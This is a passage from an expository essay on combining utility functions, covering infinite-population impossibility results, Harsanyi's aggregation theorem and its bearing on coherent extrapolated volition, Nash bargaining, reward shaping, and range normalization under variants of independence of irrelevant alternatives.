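The conflict remains even if the Pareto condition applies only when everyone gains. In *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, Lauwers (2014) gives an example in which welfare rises along an infinite line of people, from values near 0 to values near 2. Shifting these values one place along the line can make everyone better off. In another of his examples, one person in every hundred has welfare 1 in the first world, 99 in every hundred have welfare 1 in the second, and everyone else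 has 0. Both worlds have infinitely many people at each welfare level, so renaming the people turns one world into the other.

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, proved that a renaming is compatible with Pareto exactly when repeating it eventually brings each person back to their starting place. Swapping persons 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on forever is compatible with Pareto, as is swapping 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. But doing the first set of swaps and then the second sends person 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and never back, so no transitive ranking that respects Pareto can be indifferent to both renamings.

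A common weaker test counts only renamings that move finitely many people. Basu and Mitra (2003) proved in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* that no utility function passes even this test if it also satisfies strong Pareto, which says that raising someone's welfare without lowering anyone else's makes a world better. This holds even if welfare can only be 0 or 1. Match the people one-to-one with the fractions between 0 and 1. For every real number r between 0 and 1, let world r give welfare 1 to the people whose fractions are below r, and 0 to the rest. Raising one more person to 1 must increase the world's value, so there is a gap between the values of world r and the improved world. If s is larger than r, world s has infinitely many more people at 1 than world r. Swapping at most two people in the improved world r therefore makes everyone at 1 in it also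 at 1 in world s, with others at 1 only in world s. The swap doesn't change the improved world's value, so by strong Pareto that value is below world s's, and the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r. Each real number between 0 and 1 would then have its own gap containing a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking without numbers can exist. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. Zame showed that no such ranking has an explicit description, and Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, showed the same for worlds with only two welfare levels. Zame also argued that almost all pairs of worlds would have no strict ranking. Greinecker and Nielsen refuted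 that claim with a counterexample in a 2025 correction to Zame's paper, but confirmed his other theorems.

Explicit rules are still possible if they may leave some pairs of worlds unranked. One rule from Lauwers's survey numbers the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, and compares two worlds only if, from some point on, one of them is at least as good for each person. It then adds up everyone's welfare before that point. It can't compare the sequence 0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, … with 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, …, because after any point some people are better off in the first and others in the second. The overtaking criterion ranks the first sequence higher because its running total is always larger.

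Another way out is to weaken Pareto. If welfare comes only in whole numbers from 1 upwards, the welfare of the worst-off person is an anonymous utility function that rises whenever everyone gains, though it ignores most gains that don't reach everyone. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) credits Basu and Mitra with this result and with a proof that no such function exists if welfare can take every value between 0 and 1. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) shows that, under a related condition called almost weak Pareto, a utility function is impossible exactly when no complete ranking can be explicitly constructed.

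Discounting gives up anonymity instead. It yields a usable function, but the result depends heavily on the discount rate. In figures that Lauwers reproduces, a dollar invested today must return about 16 dollars after 200 years at a rate of 1.4%, and about 206 dollars at 2.7%. A procedure that combines the values of people alive today avoids the whole problem because there are finitely many of them.

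### Should every renaming count?

Armstrong's simple theory of intertheoretic comparison includes a symmetry axiom, which requires that the result not depend on how an agent's strategies are labelled or on the details of how it carries them out. A commenter, AlexMennen, objected that real strategies and outcomes have internal structure, which an arbitrary renaming can destroy. He preferred independence of irrelevant alternatives, which conflicts with symmetry.

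His main example is a strategy that depends on an observation. An agent will see how a coin lands and then do a or b. The strategy "ab" means doing a after heads and b after tails. Doing a instead of b adds 2 to the agent's expected utility if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, whatever the agent would have done in the other case.

| | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utility | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
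| After swapping the actions for heads | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| After swapping only aa and ab | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, a is still better than b by 1 after tails. In the last row, a is worse than b after tails if the agent would have done a after heads, and better if it would have done b after heads. No utility function that adds up separate contributions from heads and tails has these values. Only 8 of the 24 ways of renaming the four strategies preserve this additive form, so if we require invariance under the other 16, we test a procedure on values that an agent with such a utility function couldn't have.

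This objection succeeds for strategies, but it makes neutrality depend on which structure we decide to recognize. If we describe outcomes in enough detail, no two are interchangeable and neutrality no longer rules out any procedure. The conflict over single winners then disappears too. *Breaking ties in collective decision making* (2017) gives a general condition under which restricted versions of anonymity and neutrality allow a rule to return one strict ranking, and the condition always holds if neutrality doesn't apply to any renaming of the options.

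In an infinite population, considering only renamings that preserve structure doesn't avoid a conflict with Pareto. If people are arranged in a line, moving everyone one place along keeps their order and the distances between them, but requiring the result to stay the same after this shift conflicts with Pareto. Requiring it to stay the same after two people swap places causes no conflict, even though the swap disturbs the order. To reject invariance under the shift, we have to hold that it matters which particular person gains.

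### Armstrong's permutation argument

Symmetry can also do useful work by fixing the relative units of two utility functions. In *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, Armstrong (2017) starts with an agent that gives equal credence to u and v, where swapping some pairs of options turns each function into the other. For example, two people might want the same cake:

| | First person gets it | Second person gets it | They share it |
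|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| v | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| u + v | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Armstrong concludes that the agent should maximize u + v, because u and v differ only in their labels. Symmetry alone shows only that the first two options are equally good. If we also assume that the answer is a weighted sum, the weights must be equal, and sharing is the best option. AlexMennen could accept this example, because swapping the two people preserves the structure of the situation. He suggested that we compare people's preferences partly by noticing that they look alike, with each person's preferences centred on that person.

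The mirror argument no longer applies when the credences are 49% and 51%. Armstrong's extension requires only that u and v contain the same list of values in some order, as in his example with five strategies worth −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5 on each scale. He treats v as u applied after reshuffling the strategies. Uncertainty about values then becomes ordinary uncertainty about each strategy's outcome, and the agent maximizes the credence-weighted sum of u and v. Range, max-mean and variance normalization all give the same result here because they depend only on the list of values.

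Owen Cotton-Barratt suspected the argument was getting "something for nothing", and suggested that a different initial matching of strategies might change the recommendation. Armstrong replied correctly that it would not. But the argument assumes that two functions with the same list of values have equal stakes. Suppose u depends on how many people survive and v depends on the colour of a wall. After rescaling, their lists could match exactly, although the reshuffling would pair saving a life with painting the wall blue. The case for counting only structure-preserving renamings is stronger in this example, because the matching numbers give no reason to think the colour matters as much as the lives. Armstrong called the argument suggestive and did not regard it as proof that each function should get its own normalization.

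## What if each value has its own arbitrary unit?

If one source's values concern lives and another's concern the colour of a wall, matching lists of numbers don't show that their units are worth the same. This problem arises for any source that supplies only preferences over gambles, because the unit of its utility function is arbitrary. A theorem from the 1950s gives a strong reason to add such functions together, but it doesn't determine how much one source's unit is worth relative to another's.

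### Why the result must be a weighted sum

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved that the combined utility function must be a weighted sum of the sources' utility functions, plus a constant. He assumed that each source's preferences over gambles fit a utility function, that the combined preferences do too, and that the combined preferences rank two gambles equally whenever every source does.

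An example with two people shows what goes wrong otherwise. Each person will end up either satisfied or not, and an AI values only the outcome in which both are satisfied.

| | Both satisfied | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person's utility | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second person's utility | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI's utility | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability in gamble G | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
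| Probability in gamble H | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each person has a 50% chance of being satisfied in either gamble, so both are indifferent between the two. But the AI's expected utility is 1/4 for G and 1/2 for H, because its utility depends on whether the two people are satisfied together, which matters to neither of them.

*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a short proof that such a pair of gambles exists for any combined function that isn't a weighted sum. The proof treats each utility function as a vector with one entry per outcome. If the combined function's vector isn't a sum of multiples of the sources' vectors and (1, 1, …, 1), it has a nonzero part w at right angles to all of them. The first gamble makes all outcomes equally likely, and the second adds a small multiple εw to those probabilities. The probabilities still add up to 1 because w is at right angles to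 (1, 1, …, 1), and no source's expected utility changes because w is at right angles to each source's vector. But the combined expected utility rises by ε times the squared length of w, which contradicts the third assumption. In the table, w points along (1, −1, −1, 1), and adding a quarter of that vector turns G into H.

Indifference alone doesn't determine the signs of the weights, since an AI that minimized everyone's utility would also satisfy the third assumption. Hänni shows that the weights can't be negative if the combined utility function must also rank one gamble at least as high as another whenever every source does. Border (1985), in *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem*, notes that Harsanyi's proof used unstated assumptions but the theorem holds without them.

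### The missing exchange rate

Suppose the combined function is u + v, and someone records v in a new unit, so that v′ = 10v. The same function is then written u + 0.1v′. In general, if we multiply a source's utilities by k, we must divide its weight by k to keep the result the same. The theorem holds before and after the change, and it would also hold for u + 10v or u + 0.001v. It requires some exchange rate between the sources, but allows any positive rate.

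Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that we can turn any weighted sum into a plain one by choosing each person's unit so that it already includes the weight. The sources may therefore count unequally even when the sum has no visible weights.

Amartya Sen objected that the weights can also change from one profile to the next, because Harsanyi's theorem considers only one profile at a time. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered with a version of the theorem that covers all profiles of expected-utility sources and adds IIA in Sen's form. The weights are then the same for every profile, and anonymity makes them equal. But a sum with fixed weights fails unit invariance, just as the plain sum does.

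Mongin showed that if we require unit invariance, IIA and strong Pareto, one source's strict preferences always prevail. Sen's impossibility therefore still holds when the inputs are limited to expected-utility sources. Kalai and Schmeidler found much the same under their own conditions.

Harsanyi's result involves comparisons between people, though his assumptions are stated without them. Mongin traces these comparisons to the requirement that the combined preferences obey expected utility theory. Suppose we mix x and y half-and-half with the same third option. This halves each source's difference in utility between x and y and shifts each source's numbers by a separate amount. Under expected utility theory, such mixing can't reverse the ranking of x and y. Given IIA and Pareto, this is equivalent to the ranking staying the same when we shift each source's numbers separately and change all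 their units by the same factor, as we would expect if gains were comparable across sources.

Philosophers disagree about whether the original theorem already presupposes such comparisons. John Broome thought it did, while Richard Jeffrey thought the comparisons followed from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reject both views. They say the weights convert each person's utility into moral value, much as prices allow a shop to add up metres of cloth and kilos of flour without comparing lengths to masses. On any of these views, someone has to supply the weights.

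### Is the sum a total of well-being?

Harsanyi presented his theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Sen and John Weymark replied that he had shown only that we should add up numbers derived from choices between gambles, and that those numbers may not measure well-being.

Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Total well-being is 10 whether two people have 5 units each or one has 10 and the other has none. But total utility is about 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one, so adding utilities ranks the equal outcome higher. Prioritarians rank it higher too, because they give extra weight to gains for the worse off. The theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. It leads to utilitarianism if people should be risk-neutral about their own well-being, and to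 prioritarianism if they should be cautious.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat her comparison with boxes. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice the size" could refer to length, area or volume. If well-being is like this, Harsanyi was free to choose utility as its scale. But other scales are possible, such as how many years in one state of health are worth a year in another, and it isn't obvious that a scale based on gambles deserves priority. Greaves also accepts a separate criticism, that Harsanyi's theorem supports at most a weighted sum of well-being.

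If a procedure takes only preferences over gambles as inputs, this objection changes what we may call the sum, but not the argument for using a sum. The objection matters more if someone chooses the weights by appealing to fairness, because equal gains in utility may not be equal gains in well-being.

### Harsanyi's theorem and coherent extrapolated volition

AlexMennen applied the theorem to Yudkowsky's proposal in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. He argued that an AI that maximizes anything other than a weighted sum of people's utilities risks making a choice that everybody opposes. He was thinking of people who want to add a term for equality. Suppose an AI adds two people's utilities and subtracts the gap between them. A fair coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, while a safe option gives each 0.4. Both people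 prefer the coin flip, but the AI scores either result of the flip at 0 and the safe option at 0.8, so it chooses the safe option.

A commenter gave an example where the weights depend on the topic. Alice gives a cure for prostate cancer 10 units of utility and a cure for breast cancer 15, and Bob gives them 100 and 150. If we double Bob's weight on prostate cancer and Alice's on breast cancer, the prostate cancer cure wins by 210 to 180, even though both people consider it less valuable. Any procedure that gives sources extra weight on the matters that concern them most could have this problem.

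These examples show why the AI should use a weighted sum, but not how to choose the weights. AlexMennen replied to the worry about utility monsters that we can multiply a monster's utility function by a small coefficient. That is true, but whoever picks the coefficients then decides how much each person counts.

Another commenter argued against the assumption that the AI should maximize expected utility at all. In the commenter's example, one agent wants the universe turned into paperclips and another wants staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. To leave neither agent worse off than fighting would, an AI must choose a lottery, such as a 50–50 one, over guaranteed paperclips or guaranteed staples. But an expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to both of its possible outcomes. The commenters discussed letting a coin flip decide which utility function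 the AI gets, which gives both agents a fair chance. But then the agents' bargain combines their preferences before the AI exists, and the AI's utility function represents only one of them.

### When sources disagree about probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose u's source thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and v's source thinks it is 20%. If we apply the same reasoning to bets on the weather, we must add u's expected utility under the first source's probabilities to v's expected utility under the second's. An outcome x then contributes 0.8u(x) + 0.2v(x) in rain and 0.2u(x) + 0.8v(x) in dry weather. The combined agent mostly follows the first source's tastes when it rains and the second's when it's dry, although neither source's tastes depend on the weather.

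No agent with one utility function and one set of probabilities behaves this way unless a source has zero weight or the two sources want the same things. Philippe Mongin proved more generally in 1995 that when sources differ enough in both beliefs and tastes, such an agent can respect their unanimous preferences only by following one of them. The strong Pareto condition rules out even this, because it requires the other sources' preferences to break ties when the favoured source is indifferent.

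One reply in the discussion of coherent extrapolated volition was that an AI could estimate probabilities better than people do, so it should respect only what everyone would want if they had its information. Giving up the stronger Pareto condition is a small loss here. If two people both favour a duel because each expects to win, they agree only because at least one of them is mistaken. This reply works only if people with the same information would reach the same probabilities, which not all philosophers accept.

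### Which comparisons allow which rules?

Which procedures remain depends on how much freedom we allow in the units. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) compares several invariance tests while keeping IIA and strong Pareto fixed. The first row of the table gives the utilities of two options for two sources, and each later row changes those utilities.

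| Change | Option x | Option y | Higher sum | Better worst-off position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 9) | (4, 5) | x | y |
| Add 5 to the first source | (6, 9) | (9, 5) | x | x |
| Take square roots for both | (1, 3) | (2, 2.24) | y | y |
| Multiply the first source by 10 | (10, 9) | (40, 5) | y | x |

Changing each person's unit separately can change both which option has the larger sum and who is worst off. Adding a different constant to each person's utilities can change only who is worst off, and applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities can change only which option has the larger sum.

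The theorems show that few other rules are possible:

| Changes that must not affect the result | What sources can compare | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A separate unit and zero for each source | Nothing | Dictatorship |
| A separate zero for each, with a common unit | Gains and losses | Weighted sums; with anonymity, the plain sum |
| The same increasing function for everyone | Levels | With anonymity and two further conditions, leximin |

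Leximin chooses the option whose worst-off source is better off. If those sources are equally well off, it compares the next worst-off, and so on. The two further conditions require that sources indifferent between all options don't affect the ranking, and that the rule isn't the reverse of leximin, in which the comparison starts with the best-off source. Without anonymity, weights in the second row can be zero if the Pareto condition is weak, so that row includes dictatorship as an extreme case.

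Making both gains and levels comparable allows more rules, but fewer than one might expect. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, considers a rule that treats (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. If changing everyone's unit and zero together must not affect the ranking, the rule must also treat (10, 10) as equally good as (9, 12) and (6, 18). The better-off person's gain must therefore always be twice the other's loss to offset it, however unequal the two become. A rule that requires a larger gain for each unit of loss as inequality grows needs more information, such as a meaningful zero.

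These results don't show that the missing comparisons are meaningless. Roberts distinguishes facts that don't exist from facts we don't know but could try to estimate. Nebel replaces utility numbers with the levels of well-being they represent. This lets us tell a real tenfold increase in well-being from a change of unit, which an invariance condition on the numbers treats alike.

Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that we can say someone safe and healthy is better off than someone in a concentration camp, even if we can't compare two people in similar circumstances. He shows that such rough comparisons can rule out many options that Pareto leaves open. For instance, suppose we know only that v's unit is worth between half and twice as much as u's. Then a gain of 3 for u outweighs a loss of 1 for v at every rate in that range,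 but whether it outweighs a loss of 2 depends on the rate.

### Nash's product

John Nash's 1950 solution to the problem of bargaining needs no exchange rate. It requires a baseline d, called the disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. Among options that leave nobody below the baseline, it picks the one with the largest product of gains,

N(x) = (u(x) − u(d)) × (v(x) − v(d)).

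Suppose d gives both sources 0, and compare options worth (2, 2) and (3, 1). Both sums are 4, while the products are 4 and 3. If we multiply the second source's utilities by 10, the options become (2, 20) and (3, 10). The sums are now 22 and 13, so they no longer tie. The products are 40 and 30, in the same order as before, because changing a source's unit multiplies every product by the same number.

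Subtracting the baseline also keeps shifts from changing the product. If we add 5 to all of the second source's original utilities, including the baseline, its gains remain 2 and 1. If we multiply the new utilities without subtracting the baseline, we get 14 and 18, and the order reverses.

A common zero isn't enough if we may move it freely. d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that separate units with a common shift give as much freedom as separate units with separate shifts. For example, suppose we add 1 to both sources, double the first, subtract 1 from both, and halve the first. This moves the first source up by 1/2 and leaves the second unchanged. Nash's rule avoids this because its zero is tied to a particular outcome, the baseline. But its ranking of x and y then depends on that third option, so it violates IIA in Sen's form.

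Nash showed that four conditions determine the product rule when the parties can also agree on gambles. The choice must be unit-invariant and Pareto-efficient, it must treat the parties alike in symmetric problems, and removing options that weren't chosen must not change it (as long as the baseline stays the same). To prove this for two parties, we set the baseline to (0, 0) and choose units that put the option with the largest product at (1, 1). Every available option then has a sum of at most 2. If one had a larger sum, a gamble giving it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1, but 1 is the largest available. We then enlarge the problem to include every pair of nonnegative utilities with a sum of at most 2. The enlarged problem is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1). Removing the added options and restoring the old units don't change the choice,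 so the option with the largest product is chosen in the original problem too.

One drawback of the rule is that someone has to choose the baseline, and the choice can change which option wins. If the second source would get −3 instead of 0 when talks fail, its gains from (2, 2) and (3, 1) become 5 and 4, the products become 10 and 12, and (3, 1) wins. The second source does worse because it has more to lose from disagreement. This may describe real bargaining well, but it is hard to defend as fair. If the status quo is the baseline, a kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave can block the slave's release, as a commenter on AlexMennen's post noted about a similar guarantee. For moral theories, it isn't clear what disagreement would be.

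The other drawback is that a product of expected utilities isn't itself an expected utility. Two outcomes worth (4, 0) and (0, 4) each have a product of 0, but a fair coin flip between them gives expected utilities of (2, 2) and a product of 4. After the coin lands, an agent using the same rule and baseline would rather flip again. We could instead calculate the product for each final outcome and maximize its expected value. This gives an ordinary utility function, but it can violate Pareto. In the table with gambles G and H, the AI's utility was the product of the two people's utilities, and the AI ranked H above G although both people were indifferent.

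### Rewards that look different but favour the same policies

In reinforcement learning, a source may supply a reward for each step an agent takes. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total of its rewards, with later ones usually discounted. This allows another change of description besides a change of unit. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add

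γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this "shaping" never changes which policies are optimal. Over a whole run, each potential added on entering a state cancels when the agent leaves it. If the final potential is 0, every policy's value changes by the same amount, −Φ(start).

Shaping should therefore leave the combined ranking of policies unchanged, which would make it a valid invariance test. In an example without discounting, three two-step routes each pass through a different middle state. We shape u's rewards by assigning a potential of 10 to the middle state of route a and 0 to every other state.

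| | Route a | Route b | Route c |
|---|---|---|---|
| u's rewards | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| u's rewards after shaping | 10, −9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| v's rewards | 0, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Sum with each step's reward normalized, before shaping | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, after shaping | 1.4 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| Sum with policy values normalized, before or after | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |

If we apply range normalization to the rewards for single steps, shaping increases u's range from 1 to 19. The difference in u between routes a and b shrinks to 1/19, and b wins instead of a. If we normalize the routes' total values instead, shaping changes nothing, because u's totals are still 1, 0 and 0. Normalizing policy values is harder, since we have to find each source's best and worst policies instead of its largest and smallest rewards. All the policies must also start in the same state, or with the same probabilities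 over states, because the amount by which shaping shifts a policy's value depends on the starting state.

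## Should options that would never be chosen affect the result?

Under range normalization, a source's worst option helps determine how much the source counts, even though that option usually cannot win. Suppose the sources u and v from the first worked example instead have weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so that A wins. Someone then adds option D, which both sources consider worse than B.

| | A | B | C | D |
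|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source u | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Source v | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum without D | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.09 | |
| Source u, normalized with D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weighted sum with D | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.365 | 0.225 |

With D on the list, B wins by 0.725 to 0.55. D leaves v's range unchanged but doubles u's, which halves the weight of u's preference for A over B. Max-mean and variance normalization also choose A without D and B with it. Anyone who wants B can therefore get it by adding an option that u's source would hate, even if nobody would ever choose that option. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) reports that Arrow called range normalization "extremely unsatisfactory" because such options can affect it.

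### Several requirements with one name

Economists use the phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for several requirements, and a procedure can meet one while failing another. An option is dominated if another option, or a gamble on other options, is at least as good for every source and better for at least one. An option is redundant if a gamble on the other options is equally good for every source.

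| Requirement | What the tester changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise IIA | What the sources think of options other than x and y | The ranking of x and y |
| Menu independence | Which other options are available | The ranking of the options that remain |
| Nash's condition | Removes options that didn't win, but keeps the baseline | The winner |
| Independence of dominated options | Adds or removes dominated options | The ranking of the other options |
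| Independence of redundant options | What the sources think of redundant options, which must stay redundant | The ranking of the other options |

Arrow described his condition in terms of choosing from a menu, the set of options available at the time. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that he required opinions about options outside the menu to have no effect, and that he also assumed menu independence without saying so. Together, these imply pairwise IIA. Menu independence lets us shrink the menu to x and y without changing their ranking. Every other option is then outside the menu, so opinions about it can't affect how x and y are ranked.

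Range normalization over the menu fails the first four requirements. Removing D changes the winner from B back to A, and so does raising the value u assigns to D to the level of B. But it meets the last requirement. A redundant option is equivalent to a gamble on other options, as an option worth 0.5 to both u and v is equivalent to an even gamble on A and B. A gamble can't be better than a source's best option or worse than its worst, so adding a redundant option never widens the range.

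A sum with fixed units and weights passes all five, because each option's total depends only on its own utilities. But it fails unit invariance, so only someone who already knows how the sources' units compare can use it.

### Pairwise IIA against symmetry

For everyone else, pairwise IIA asks too much. A small example with two equally weighted sources shows why:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
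| Source u | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Source v | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Pairwise IIA, unit invariance, anonymity and neutrality together require A, B and C to tie, even though B looks like an excellent compromise. Source u prefers A to B and source v prefers B to A, and under the first two conditions nothing else about their utilities can affect how A and B compare. With one source on each side, anonymity and neutrality require a tie, as in May's theorem. The same reasoning gives ties between B and C and between A and C.

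If the procedure produces a utility function that rates A, B and C equally, that function must also rate an even gamble on A and C the same as B. But the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 for each source, and B has a utility of 0.9. B is better according to both sources, so the procedure violates the Pareto condition.

Giving up symmetry wouldn't make pairwise IIA workable. Mongin proves that the only procedures satisfying pairwise IIA, unit invariance and strong Pareto are those in which one source's strict preferences always prevail. Peitler and Schlag prove a similar impossibility without assuming neutrality. No procedure can satisfy both of Arrow's conditions on menus and strong Pareto while treating sources anonymously and returning preferences that fit expected utility.

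*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives a related reason to think the condition is too strong. In its example, one person values three options at 1, 0 and α, and another values them at 0, 1 and α. Pairwise IIA requires the same ranking of the three options for every α between 0 and 1. But the third option is almost worthless to both people when α is near 0, and almost as good as their favorite when α is near 1. A procedure that satisfies the condition therefore can't rank the third option higher when it is a good compromise than when it is a bad one.

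### Which options should set the scale?

If the ranking of two options may depend on other options, we have to decide which ones count. The simplest answer is to count only the options currently available. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that this can lead a decision-maker to make cyclic choices. In their example, she has credence 0.4 in moral theory R and 0.3 in each of S and T.

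| | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, adding normalized utilities again amounts to a vote weighted by credence. She chooses B over A because R and T, which rank B above A, have a total credence of 0.7. She chooses C over B because R and S, which rank C above B, also total 0.7. But she chooses A over C, because S and T rank A above C and total 0.6. If she owned A, she would pay a little to swap it for B, pay again to swap B for C, and pay a third time to get A back.

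Range normalization over all three options gives A, B and C scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, so C wins. Removing B, a losing option, makes A the winner. This violates Nash's condition even though no option is dominated.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues respond by normalizing each theory across all the menus the decision-maker might face, weighted by how likely she originally thought each menu was. If the three pairs in the example are equally likely, the theories keep the units in the table, and C beats B and B beats A. C now also beats A, which removes the cycle, because R's difference of 2 at credence 0.4 outweighs the differences of 1 from S and T at 0.3 each. They use her original probabilities because updating them as she learns would change the theories' relative units, and she might then have to choose something she knew she would later regret.

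They consider another advantage more important. A decision about whether to lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but normalizing within the menu makes it equally important to both. Greaves and Lederman make the same point about two people choosing ice cream. Kate may care far more about the flavour than John does, but a scale based only on the available flavours can't represent that difference.

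*Individual and Social Welfare* (Pearce 2021) illustrates the problem with a planner who chooses between x and y for five kindergarten children. Under x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If we normalize each child's utility over x and y alone, the option that is better for the child is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, so x wins by 4 to 1.

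Peitler and Schlag add four possible outcomes that the planner can't choose. In each, a different one of the healthy children dies. Suppose a healthy child values dying at 0, having 1,000 toys at 0.999 and having 1,001 at 1. The total for x is still 4, but the total for y is now almost 5. The added outcomes would never be chosen even if they were available, but without them the planner can't see that the four children give up very little under y.

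The menu itself also seems to matter in some cases. In an example from Sen, someone at dinner prefers taking no apple to taking the last one in the basket, but would prefer to take an apple if there were two. We can accommodate such manners and preserve menu independence by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options. The kindergarten case is harder to explain away, and it supports using the wider scale.

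The drawback is that someone has to know roughly where an option falls among all the possible ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that this will often be impractical, but they want a standard for what is right rather than a method people can easily follow. The difficulty is more serious for an AI that has to compute an answer. Greaves and Lederman also doubt that "possible" has clear enough boundaries. In the example with u and v, the winner depends on whether D counts as possible.

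### What the weaker conditions imply

Relative utilitarianism is the economists' name for adding range-normalized utilities with equal weights. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that this is the only procedure that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The main change is that they replace IIA with independence of redundant options, which doesn't require the result to ignore how strong people's preferences are. They open by claiming that comparisons between people must violate IIA if they rest on preferences alone. To tell whether one person prefers x to y more strongly than another does, we have to see how each ranks x and y against other options.

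Peitler and Schlag reach the same formula from conditions closer to Arrow's. They call an option comparable to a set of options if each source values some gamble on the set exactly as much as the option. The gamble may differ between sources, whereas a redundant option needs a single gamble that works for all of them. An option worth 0 to both u and v is comparable to A and B, because B is also worth 0 to u and A is also worth 0 to v. It isn't redundant, because no gamble on A and B is worth 0 to both sources. D is neither comparable nor redundant, because u values it below everything else.

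The two theorems relax different demands of Arrow's. The first requires that opinions about options outside the menu have no effect, and that removing options from the menu have no effect if they are comparable to those that remain. The only procedure that also satisfies expected utility, strong Pareto and anonymity is the sum of utilities normalized over the menu. The second theorem keeps full menu independence but requires ignoring only opinions about comparable options outside the menu. The sum must then use utilities normalized over all possible options. The proofs need at least 2n + 4 possible options for n sources, and with fewer than 2n + 1, other procedures also meet the conditions.

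With two sources, the main task of the proof is to find the weights, since Harsanyi's theorem already establishes that the result is a weighted sum. We scale both sources to run from 0 to 1 and add two options, one worth (1, 0) and the other worth (0, 1). Each source already has options worth 0 and 1, so the new ones are comparable and can't change the ranking of the rest. The new options are mirror images, so they must be equally good, which makes the weights equal. In the example of A, B and C above, A and C are already these two options. The sum is therefore u + v, and B wins with 1.8, against 1 for both A and C.

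This proof also shows that the theorem assumes it is equally good to give everything to either source and nothing to the other. This symmetry is reasonable if we know only the sources' preferences over gambles. If we had evidence that one person's best and worst outcomes were much further apart in well-being than another's, we would have a reason to reject the symmetry, and the theorem would no longer apply.

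A similar conflict arises in bargaining. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, looks for a rule that chooses as an expected-utility maximizer would. Nash's product rule doesn't. Peitler finds that, for such a rule, Nash's condition on removing options is incompatible with unit invariance, Pareto efficiency and symmetry. These are compatible with a weaker condition, which requires the choice to stay the same when losing options are removed only if each party's best available option is still worth as much to that party as before.

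The resulting rule sets each party's utility to 0 at the baseline and 1 at its best option, then maximizes the sum. Suppose three options are worth (1, 0.3), (0.5, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two parties, with a baseline of (0, 0). The sums are 1.3, 1.2 and 1, so the first option wins. If the third option becomes unavailable, the second party's best is 0.7. Rescaling gives the remaining options sums of about 1.43 and 1.5, so the second option wins.

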